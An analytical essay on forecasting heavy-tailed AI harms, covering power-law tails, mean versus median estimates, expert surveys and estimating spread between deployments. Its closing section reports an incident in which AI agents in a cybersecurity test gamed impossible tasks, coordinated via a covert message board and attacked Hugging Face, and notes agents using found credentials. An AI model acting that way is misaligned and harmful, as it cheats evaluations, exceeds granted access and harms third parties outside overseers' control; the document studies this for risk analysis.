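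The density exponent was 1.74, so α is 0.74, the mean is infinite, and events at least ten times as large are only 5.5 times rarer. The power law passed the plausibility test with p = 0.52. A log-normal and a truncated power law both fitted slightly better, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues continued with the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

The infinite mean applies to the number of victims and may not apply to financial losses. For instance, if losses grow as the number of victims to the power 0.7, their tail exponent is 0.74/0.7 ≈ 1.06, which is above 1, so their mean is finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that larger data breaches cost less per record. The ranking by victims also differs from the ranking by cost, since one of the four billion-dollar events ranks only seventh by victims.

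They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the MOVEit file-transfer breach, the largest in their data, would occur every 206 years on average. They put its cost at $200 billion by assuming that an event the size of MOVEit costs $2 billion and that losses rise in proportion to the number of victims. The $2 billion is rounded up from CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion, the largest loss among the four billion-dollar events. Using MOVEit's actual cost of about $1 billion would halve the $200 billion estimate. The 206 years is an average over 10,000 resampled datasets, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The datasets with the thinnest tails produce the longest waiting times, so they affect this average most. Combining α = 0.74 with their figure of 4.2 years for an event the size of MOVEit gives about 127 years.

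### What AI incident databases can support

A direct test for heavy tails in AI harms would need the amount of harm in each of many incidents, but the main public databases mostly record categories. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, has a severity scale that distinguishes a "small number" of people killed or gravely injured from "many". MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the same incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for ten types of harm. According to TIME, the researchers had not fully validated these ratings when they released the tool.

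Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 had a rating of 1 and ten had a rating of 5, so about one recorded incident in 150 has the top rating. These counts can't give a tail exponent, because the ratings have no fixed distances between them. If a rating of 5 starts at losses 100 times as large as a rating of 1, the data imply an α of about 1.1 and a finite mean. If it starts at losses 10,000 times as large, α is about 0.5 and the mean is infinite.

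Giudici and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the order of the ratings and the number of incidents at each level. Their concentration index is highest for environmental harm, but this is not evidence of a heavy tail. Nearly all the ratings for direct environmental harm are at the bottom of the scale, so it scores lowest on their separate measure of severity. They caution that high concentration does not by itself mean greater severity.

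Even rough amounts would help, but the available ones are too coarse. MIT shows how many incidents harmed or exposed more than 1,000 people and how many more than a million. Two counts are enough to calculate an α but not to test the fit, since a straight line fits any two points. Other data have too few severe cases. In a set of self-driving car incidents, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% were rated negligible or minor and only three "substantial".

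These databases can help researchers compare types of harm and find severe cases to study, but they cannot show whether AI losses follow a power law. Even if every entry recorded an exact loss, missing reports could distort the tail.

### When a finite number of users helps

The total number of users caps a fault's reach, so reach always has a finite mean and variance. A low cap helps with planning, because the operator of 1,000 deployments knows that at most 1,000 can fail. But if the cap is far above anything in the data, the mean depends mostly on the cap. For example, if reach starts at one user and follows a power law with α = 0.74, the mean is 14 users with a cap of 1,000, 100 with a cap of a million, and 620 with a cap of a billion, while the median stays between 2 and 3.

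The data rarely show where the cap is. If α = 1 and the smallest faults affect one user, only about one fault in a million reaches a million users, so a record of a few hundred faults looks the same with or without a cap of a million. A cap on the number of users also doesn't limit the harm to each user, which can itself be heavy-tailed.

Ahmad and Dobson calculated that a realistic cap on event size helped little in the power grid they studied. The largest event in their data had 1,540 outages, and they assumed that none could exceed 5,000. Even so, they would need about 1,090 large events, or nearly 12 years of data, to estimate the yearly number of outages in large events with a standard error of 10%. With an index based on the logarithms of event sizes, they would need only 199 events, or about two years of data.

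## Mean or median: what a forecast should report

When harms have a heavy tail, a forecast based on the mean can be many times higher than one based on the median, even if both use the same data. Which to report depends on where the spread comes from. Identical faults can start cascades of very different sizes, parameters such as R are uncertain because hardly anyone has measured them, and experts disagree. Published forecasts often combine all three into one range around one number, although each needs its own calculation. Better data would reduce the uncertainty about R but not the variation in cascade size.

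### Outcomes

Suppose the harm from a fault follows a Pareto (power-law) distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent α of 1.1. The probability that the harm exceeds x is then x^(−1.1), so the median is 2^(1/1.1), or about 1.9. The mean is α/(α − 1) = 11, which is larger than about 93% of harms.

The median is the better guide to the size of the next fault. Someone who has to pay for every fault needs the mean, because the expected total is the mean times the number of faults. For 100 faults, that total is 1,100, while 100 times the median is about 190.

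The mean is hard to estimate from a short record because much of it comes from harms too rare to appear there. In this example, the largest 1% of harms contribute 66% of the mean, and the largest one in a million contribute 28%. As a result, half of all records of 100 faults average below about 5. Even among records of a million faults, half average below about 8.4.

Roughly nine records in ten have an average below the true mean of 11. Collecting more faults hardly changes that proportion, though it does shrink the shortfall. The sample average is still unbiased, because a few of the remaining records have enormous averages that bring the mean across all records up to 11. But an operator has only one record, and its average is probably too low.

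Pasquale Cirillo describes harms with α of 1 or less as unpredictable in his part of the review *Forecasting* (2020). For α between 1 and 2, he warns that a reliable average may need more observations than anyone has. He also cites a cautious rule of thumb from the statistician Nassim Taleb that treats anything with α up to 2.5 as unpredictable in practice. The cyber events discussed earlier, with α = 0.74 for the number of victims, and all five of the main activity measures from teams of AI agents fall well below that threshold.

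Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a remedy for harms whose upper limit is too high to show in the data. If harm Y lies between L and a very high limit H, the analyst replaces it with

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

With L = 1 and H = 1 million users, a harm of 1,000 stays almost exactly 1,000, one of 500,000 becomes 693,000, and one of 990,000 becomes 4.6 million. Z has no upper limit, so the analyst can fit its tail with extreme value theory and then convert the result back into a mean for Y, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean. For α = 0.74 and the same H, cutting the power law off at H gave a mean of 100. If Z follows that power law instead, the shadow mean is about 123.

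*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to pandemics, whose death tolls look like data with an infinite mean even though they can't exceed the world population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies it to wars. The standard deviation it calculates is always larger than the one in the historical record, in one case three times as large. For AI, the analyst would have to supply H, such as the number of people who use a model, and estimate α from a handful of large events, so the result would be finite but could still be far off.

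### An uncertain R

Suppose a fault's R is either 0.5 or 0.98, and both seem equally likely. In a very large population, the mean cascade size, 1/(1 − R), is 2 in the first case and 50 in the second, so the expected size is their average, 26. Averaging R first gives 0.74, which would understate the expected size as 1/0.26, or about 3.8.

Averaging R first underestimates the size because 1/(1 − R) rises faster and faster as R approaches 1. An R that is higher than expected adds more to the mean size than an equally large error in the other direction takes away. The branching model's formula for cascade sizes shows where the difference lies:

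| | R is 0.74 | R is 0.5 or 0.98, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 2 | 2 |
| Mean size | 3.8 | 26 |
| Chance of 10 or more | 9% | 13% |
| Chance of 100 or more | 0.02% | 3.1% |
| Chance of 1,000 or more | almost 0 | 0.5% |

The median is the same in both columns, but the chance of reaching 100 deployments is almost 200 times higher when R is uncertain.

Even a small probability that R exceeds 1 can account for most of the expected number of affected deployments. In a fleet of 1,000, a fault affects about 2 deployments on average if R is 0.5 and about 340 if R is 1.5. If there is a 99% chance that R is 0.5 and a 1% chance that it is 1.5, the expected number is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 340 ≈ 5.4, and almost two thirds of that comes from the 1% chance.

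This kind of uncertainty often takes little work to reduce. An investigator who traces 100 affected deployments would find that they directly affected about 50 others if R is 0.5 and about 98 if it is 0.98. Chance variation is only 7 to 10 either way, so the investigator could almost certainly tell from the count which value is right. Even knowing that R is 0.98, they could not predict whether the next cascade would stop at one deployment or reach thousands.

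### Five experts

When experts disagree about how likely something is, someone has to combine their probabilities into one. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%. The median is 2% and the mean is 14.6%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability, which here is 3.1%. The following table changes one expert's answer at a time.

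| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 60% | 2% | 14.6% | 3.1% |
| Highest is 90% instead of 60% | 2% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Lowest is one in a million instead of 0.1% | 2% | 14.6% | 0.8% |
| Middle is 9% instead of 2% | 9% | 16.0% | 4.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the high answers. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low ones, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. The median isn't affected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, but with so few experts it depends entirely on the middle one or two answers.

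A good argument for the mean is that it equals the probability of the disaster if one of the five experts is right and we have no idea which. The expected cascade size was 26 for the same reason. For a disaster that would cost $10 billion, the mean gives an expected loss of $1.46 billion, whereas the median would give $200 million.

The argument assumes that every answer deserves equal trust. The expert who said 60% contributes 12 of the mean's 14.6 percentage points, so if that person misread the question, most of the mean comes from an error. The median and the geometric mean make more sense if the experts have seen much the same evidence and differ mainly because of errors of judgement.

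Outliers are a particular problem when they can occur on only one side. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the results of a much older survey, which asked by what year there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could not pick a year in the past, but they could pick any year up to 5000. In a group of 100, one person who picks 5000 instead of 2040 raises the mean by about 30 years.

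### What researchers said about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version of a question asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it.

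AI Impacts, which runs the survey series, conducted the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A journalist could therefore report that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled, using the median, or that it had risen by about an eighth, using the mean.

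The doubling is probably the less informative of the two. Respondents tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. Across three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had moved from that group to an answer below 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

The mean, unlike the median, depends heavily on the highest answers. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. Even if everyone in the lower three quarters had given the highest answer possible for their quarter, the top quarter would still account for about half of the mean. Reporting the quartiles is more useful than reporting the mean or median alone, because it shows that the top and bottom quarters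 of researchers differ by a factor of 25 or more.

Neither the mean nor the median can correct for an unrepresentative sample. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded to the 2024 survey, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. When *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of a Harvard debate a similar question, the mean was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% band. The two were close because the answers were fairly symmetrical, but both describe people who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

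A narrow spread can be just as misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question. Their median was 10.0%, and 90% of them gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts gave. The choice between mean and median hardly matters here, but because language models share errors, the 241 answers amount to far fewer independent opinions.

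### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

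The study reports the mean of these probabilities. If organisations and governments take no further measures, the mean probability of catastrophe is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It is highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%. A practical advantage of means is that the probabilities of the five levels still add up to 100%, whereas medians may not. If three experts divide their points among three levels as 80/20/0, 0/80/20 and 20/0/80, the median for each level is 20%, so the medians add up to only 60%.

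The range of 16.9% to 26.4% around the highest figure is a 95% confidence interval for the panel's mean. It indicates how much the mean might change with a different set of similar experts. The experts' individual estimates varied far more widely, and Saeri and colleagues found that they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. With 34 raters, one person who moves from 0% to 100% raises the mean by about 3 percentage points.

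The study also gives a mean severity on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. Because this is a mean of level numbers, it can't stand in for expected loss. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm, between $1 million and $100 million, has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of level 1 and level 5. But the expected loss from the second risk is at least $50 billion, 500 times the maximum loss from the first. The study uses medians for ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, where the steps have no dollar value.

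The panel's 18 probabilities imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.5% or more. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities this way, because they did not ask about joint probabilities and catastrophes are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

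The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and are not trained forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did. Reporting the median instead of the mean would not remove a bias that most of the panel shares.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

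*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how AI changes the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine security experts supplied estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight kinds, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts.

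The forecasts give the mean yearly damage and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the simulated results. In the human experts' model, the mean was above this range, so fewer than a quarter of the simulated results were as high as the mean. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every factor from that expert's estimates, so a single expert with very high estimates can greatly raise the mean. If eight experts expected $10 million in damage and the ninth expected $1 billion, the mean would be $120 million, 12 times what eight of the nine expected.

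Such an estimate may be bold or careless, and the study found signs of carelessness. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure for attacks without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Such an error at the high end could greatly change the mean but would barely affect the median.

The method itself, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe, uses a different kind of average at each stage. Experts give a best guess, meaning the value they consider most likely (the mode), along with a lowest and a highest plausible value. Between rounds, the organisers summarise the answers with medians, to limit the influence of outliers. The final result is a mean. For quantities without a natural limit, such as the number of attackers,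 the method fits a distribution with limits a and b and mode m, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6

With limits of 1 and 100 and a best guess of 10, the mean is 23.5, more than twice the best guess. Multiplying the best guesses for several such factors would greatly underestimate the expected damage.

The same formula helps explain why, in two of the nine models, expected damage was lower when attackers used the best AI systems of October 2025 than when they used none. This was partly because the language model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the starting estimates. For example, if the range narrows from 1–100 to 8–20 while the best guess rises from 10 to 12, the mean falls from 23.5 to 12.7, because losing the long upper range outweighs the higher best guess. Comparing only means would make this drop look like a benefit of AI.

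The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They also acknowledge that their ranges cover only uncertainty about the average damage, not variation from case to case, so the ranges probably underestimate the risk when damage has a heavy tail.

Simulating uncertain averages can show how likely expected damage is to exceed some amount, but not how likely actual damage is to exceed it. Suppose everyone agrees that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $200 billion in damage. Expected damage is then $2 billion a year, so we can be certain that it exceeds $1 billion, but actual damage will exceed $1 billion in only one year out of 100 on average. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* aims to support claims about both expected and actual damage.

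### Exceedance curves

An exceedance curve gives the probability that total harm exceeds each possible amount. To build one, an analyst draws values for the uncertain parameters, such as R, and uses them to simulate a year, including the number of seeds, how far each spreads and how much harm it does. After many repetitions, the share of simulated years in which total harm exceeds each amount gives the curve. Murray and colleagues list a two-stage simulation of this kind as a possible extension of their method.

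The last three rows of the table for an uncertain R are points on such a curve for a single cascade. The median is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, and the mean is the area under the curve when harm can't be negative. If the tail is so heavy that this area is infinite, the curve still gives the chance of exceeding any particular amount.

In practice, forecasters report only a few points on a probability distribution. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progresses rapidly, the median forecast for 2031 is $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

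These two points provide little information about the worst outcomes. A log-normal distribution through both of them puts the 99% quantile at about $187 billion, while a power law puts it at about $348 billion. Anyone who needs the chance of a loss above $300 billion would have to ask the experts about it directly, or accept that the answer depends mostly on the choice of curve.

A quantile reported alone also doesn't show how large the losses beyond it could be. If one fault has a 0.5% chance of costing $1 million and another has a 0.5% chance of costing $1 billion, the 99% quantile of the loss is zero for both. Quantiles also can't be added. If two independent faults each have a 0.8% chance of causing a loss, the 99% quantile is zero for each. But the chance that at least one causes a loss is about 1.6%, so the 99% quantile of their combined loss is above zero. An operator who accepts at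 most a 1% chance of loss, but checks each fault separately, would approve both even though together they exceed that limit.

Medians are hard to combine. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert forecast was a 10% chance, with rapid progress, that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, and a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. Dividing the first median by the second may not give the share of the risk that a typical expert attributes to AI, because the two medians may come from different people. The institute instead calculated each expert's share and took the median, which was 67%.

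### Should anyone forecast a single number?

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that single-number forecasts are a mistake when the tail is heavy. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, in an exchange with the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues, they argue that a process calls for precautions if it multiplies and can produce extreme outcomes, whatever number a forecaster gives. The Pareto example supports their statistical argument. If an operator with 100 past faults uses their average as the forecast, it will probably be less than half the true mean, and nothing in the record will show that it is wrong.

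Forecasters can reply that many of their questions ask for the probability of an event, not an average. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked whether AI will cause an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave this a 62% chance. The answer will be yes or no, so no outlier can distort it. If a type of event has a 5% chance of happening, 100 independent cases are enough to estimate that chance to within about 2 percentage points (one standard error), however heavy-tailed the damage is.

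But this works only when there are many similar cases to learn from. Threshold forecasts also leave out how large the harm will be, since an event that kills 50 people and one that kills 50 million both count as yes. Leaving out size avoids the problem of the missing mean, but size matters most for total loss. Using several thresholds would recover some of that information, but it would turn the forecast back into an exceedance curve.

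The forecasters' track record does not settle the argument. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for several benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. But such scores usually have a maximum of 100%, so predicting them well is weak evidence that forecasters can predict heavy-tailed harms.

Forecasters have a stronger argument, which is that choosing precautions also depends on probabilities, even when nobody writes them down. For a company that cares only about expected cost, spending $10 million a year purely to avoid a $10 billion loss is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least 0.1 percentage points. A company more averse to ruin might accept a smaller reduction, but it still has to judge whether the reduction is large enough.

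## Working from incomplete records, and telling contagion from common cause

The forecasts above need a value for R, and it might seem that nobody can estimate R without knowing which deployment affected which. For cascades that have ended, two totals are enough. Suppose an operator has a record of 20 finished cascades with 60 affected deployments between them. Each cascade has one seed, so the other 40 deployments caught the fault from one of the 60. On average, each of the 60 affected 40/60 = 0.67 others. In general,

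R ≈ 1 − (seeds / affected deployments)

The mean cascade size is 1/(1 − R), so R can be estimated as 1 − 1/(mean cascade size). Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, show that this is the maximum-likelihood estimate however much spreading varies between cases, and that complete records of who infected whom would give the same number. For monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, both kinds of data give an estimate of 0.30 for R, with a 95% range of 0.21 to 0.42. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith conclude that recording the sizes of more cascades is a better way to monitor R than tracing a few in detail.

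Unequal spreading makes the estimate less certain. With 20 cascades and an R of 0.67, the standard error is about 0.1 if the offspring numbers are Poisson and about 0.3 if they are highly unequal (k = 0.1). Ignoring this inequality leads to more false alarms. In Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's simulations of 100 chains with an unchanged R, analyses that assumed overly equal spreading wrongly detected a change in 11% or 16% of cases, depending on the assumption, instead of the intended 5%.

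The formula also can't give an R of 1 or more, because every cascade has a seed. An operator who sets aside the cascades that took off and analyses the rest will therefore wrongly conclude that R is below 1. For example, if R is actually 1.5 and offspring are Poisson-distributed, the 42% of cascades that die out have a mean size of 2.7, from which the formula gives an R of 0.63.

### Missing cascades and missing cases

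Gaps in the record can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose 12 of the 20 cascades affected one deployment each, and the other eight affected 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 20.

| What is missing | Cascades counted | Deployments counted | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Ten cascades of one deployment | 10 | 50 | 0.80 |
| The largest cascade | 19 | 40 | 0.53 |
| A random half of the deployments | about 13 | about 30 | 0.56 |
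| A random half, with broken chains counted as separate cascades | about 20 | about 30 | 0.33 |

Small cascades are the easiest to miss. If each affected deployment has a 1% chance of making the news, a cascade of one deployment has a 1% chance of appearing in a database built from news reports, and a cascade of 50 has a 39% chance. Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues (2013), in *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses*, calculate how this affects estimates for a disease with a reproduction number (R) of 0.7 and a 1% chance of detection per case. They assume that one detected case leads investigators to all the others in its cluster. The average cluster has 3.3 cases, but the average detected cluster has 18.3. Using 18.3 as the average cluster size in the formula R = 1 − 1/(average cluster size) gives an R of 0.95. An R calculated from AI incident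 databases that rely on news reports would probably be too high for the same reason.

Missing cases within cascades usually lower the estimate. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that the estimate stays fairly accurate if investigators observe at least 80% of cases. The last row of the table shows another problem, which *Assessing the danger of self-sustained HIV epidemics in heterosexuals* describes for contact tracing. If investigators miss one link, they may mistake one chain for two and count a false seed. *A graph-based evidence synthesis approach to detecting outbreak clusters*, a study of dog rabies, corrects for under-reporting, but it assumes that cases go missing at random, which is not true of news coverage.

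Cauchemez and colleagues propose a method that avoids many of these problems. For each detected case, investigators ask only whether the infection came from an animal or from another person. If every case is equally likely to be detected and R is below 1, then R is one minus the share of detected cases that came from animals. Investigators don't need to know how many cases they missed or which cases belong to the same chain of infection. In the example, a random half of the 60 deployments would contain about 10 seeds and 20 others, which gives the correct R of 1 − 10/30, or 0.67. An AI company could likewise pick failures at random from its logs and check whether each one began with material from another affected deployment.

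When one detected case prompts a search for more, Cauchemez and colleagues use only the first detected case in each cluster. For a new strain of swine flu in the United States in 2011, the first detected patient had caught the virus from a pig in three of six clusters. This gives an R of about 0.5, but with so few clusters, the 95% range is wide, from about 0.2 to at least 0.8.

Counting too early also makes R look lower than it is. If an operator counts only the seed and the next two generations, a fault with an R of 0.9 has a mean size of 2.7, which would put R at 0.63 if the chains were treated as finished. The correction for cut-off chains described earlier deals with this, and *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* makes a similar adjustment to cluster sizes.

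Investigators who work backwards from a large outbreak tend to make the opposite error and overestimate spread. *Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks* explains that the chains that last long enough to be noticed are those that grew unusually fast at first. At R = 1.5, the first case in a cascade that takes off directly affects 2.1 others on average.

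An incomplete record can also distort reach, because the number of unaffected deployments may be unknown. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, but the platform had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups. A harm that affected 1,500 of the active accounts would have a reach of about 10% among those accounts but about 0.1% among all sign-ups. The platform also supplied at most 100 comments per post, so the largest discussions lost the most data, which would distort any fit to the tail.

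### Influence or similarity

The formula for R is especially misleading when investigators mistake several seeds for one. Some of the monkeypox clusters contained more than one person who had caught the virus from an animal. When Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith treated each cluster as a single chain anyway, their estimate of R rose.

Mistaking a common cause for contagion can greatly inflate the estimate of R. Suppose a faulty update makes 60 deployments fail, and none of them affects another. R is zero, but an investigator who assumes that the first failure caused all the others will estimate it as 1 − 1/60, or about 0.98. The investigator may then spend months restricting communication between deployments when the fix is to test updates better.

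Knowing which deployments are in contact may not be enough to tell whether a harm spread between them or had a common cause. In 2011 the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that influence and similarity are generally confounded in observational data on networks. People who smoke tend to have friends who smoke, either because friends influence each other or because similar people become friends. If an unrecorded trait affects both who is in contact and how they behave, researchers usually cannot tell from the data how much of the shared behavior is due to influence.

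The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose half of all agents have an impossible task and half of those agents cheat, while agents with possible tasks never do. Suppose also that 90% of each agent's contacts have the same kind of task as the agent itself, and that no agent influences another. An agent then has a 45% chance of cheating if a randomly chosen contact cheats, but only an 18% chance if that contact doesn't. This looks like contagion, but the difference disappears if the analyst knows which tasks are impossible and compares only agents with the same kind of task.

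A rising curve does not prove contagion either. The routing fault in Anthropic's systems described earlier grew fast enough to look like an outbreak, but only because the company had changed how it balanced traffic. Conversely, contagion through one widely read file can affect many agents almost at once and look like a common cause.

Investigators can better distinguish contagion from common cause by comparing when each deployment failed with when it first read something from an affected one. A failure that came before any such contact cannot be due to contagion. Contagion is more likely if failures follow first contact by a short, regular interval, even though the deployments made contact at very different times. This comparison requires logs of what each deployment read as well as what it wrote.

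The best evidence would come from isolated controls. An operator could give 1,000 agents the same model and the same mix of tasks, and let a random half read a shared message board. If 30% of the agents with access and 10% of those without it fail, the board accounts for 20 percentage points, and the other 10 would have occurred anyway. Random assignment makes hidden traits about equally common in both halves.

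The controls have to be isolated. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public setups for testing agents and found one in which two supposedly separate runs could exchange data. The same test failed to transfer data between runs in another setup.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some started leaving messages for one another on an internal server. Hundreds then used these messages to organise an attack on Hugging Face. The most detailed account of how the activity spread is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

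About 700 agents took part in the attack, and their share depends on which agents count as exposed:

| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents that OpenAI launched | tens of thousands | 3.5% or less |
| Agents that used the board from 8 to 13 July | about 1,200 | 58% |
| Agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | over 90% |

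OpenAI did not release exactly how many agents it launched, so the 3.5% is based on an assumed minimum of 20,000. The right denominator depends on where the behaviour came from. If it came from the model or the tasks, every agent with that model or those tasks was exposed. If it came from the board, only the agents that read the board were exposed.

The 1,200 probably include agents whose runs ended before the attack, so they never had the chance to join. The 533 are closer to the group that did have the chance, but they had all found the board and kept using it, which may have made them unusually likely to join. None of the three percentages applies directly to another company's agents. At most 6% of the launched agents used the board, so if every agent at another company reads a shared board as part of its job, 3.5% could be far too low.

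#### Evidence for contagion

The strongest evidence for contagion is the timing. Agents had been working on these tasks since 7 July and using the board since the evening of 8 July. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another did the same and posted the result. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, although neither the model nor the tasks had changed.

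OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. These batches help explain why the board grew, so anyone fitting an R to the number of participants would count OpenAI's launches as transmission. But the batches can't explain why over 90% of the 533 agents joined the attack, because those agents were already on the board before it.

The investigators could also trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, either directly or through others. This suggests that work spread very unequally, although the finding covers work on the board in general, not only the attack.

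The records also show how hard it is to tell copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but no one used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long. It had apparently not seen the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, a third agent created a mailbox, and within minutes a fourth looked at it and copied the design. A count of mailboxes over time would look like one habit spreading, but the agents' recorded reasoning shows both independent invention and copying. The agent that founded the main board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but METR thinks that agent's posts had inspired them.

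#### Evidence for a common cause

The agents had much in common. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. Some of that training happened while agents were using an earlier improvised board, so the model may have learned to look for one.

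The tasks were a common cause too. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had one of these. But most agents with an impossible task never used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 had an impossible one, five times as many as ever used the board. Some of the agents that didn't use it ran on different models or had less time, which may be why they never found it.

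Agents could also get the idea of using Hugging Face without the July board. In May, agents in other OpenAI runs used Hugging Face login credentials they had found on the internet.

An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents for their stated reasons for joining the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these agents, 97 cited learning about or gaining access to the test's scoring system, and 89 cited finding solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Most of the stated motives therefore came from the shared situation. One agent cited both the situation and other agents' behaviour: "task impossible, peers doing it." But these motives do not explain how the agents learned of the opportunity, and many probably learned of it from the board.

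Most likely, the shared model and tasks made the agents highly susceptible, while the board determined when they acted and what they attacked. The confounding that Shalizi and Thomas described still makes it hard to separate these influences more precisely. For example, some agents with the same task formed teams, so the agents in closest contact were also among the most similar.

Calculating an R for the attack would make little sense. With one seed and 700 affected agents, the formula gives 1 − 1/700 = 0.999 whether one post recruited all the other agents or each agent recruited the next. The cascade also didn't end naturally. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

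#### What the investigation could not settle

METR had no unexposed control group. Its roughly 1,300 transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the board, so METR cannot tell from them how many similar agents would have attacked Hugging Face without it. Even agents that never used the board may not be valid controls, because some agents also exchanged information elsewhere.

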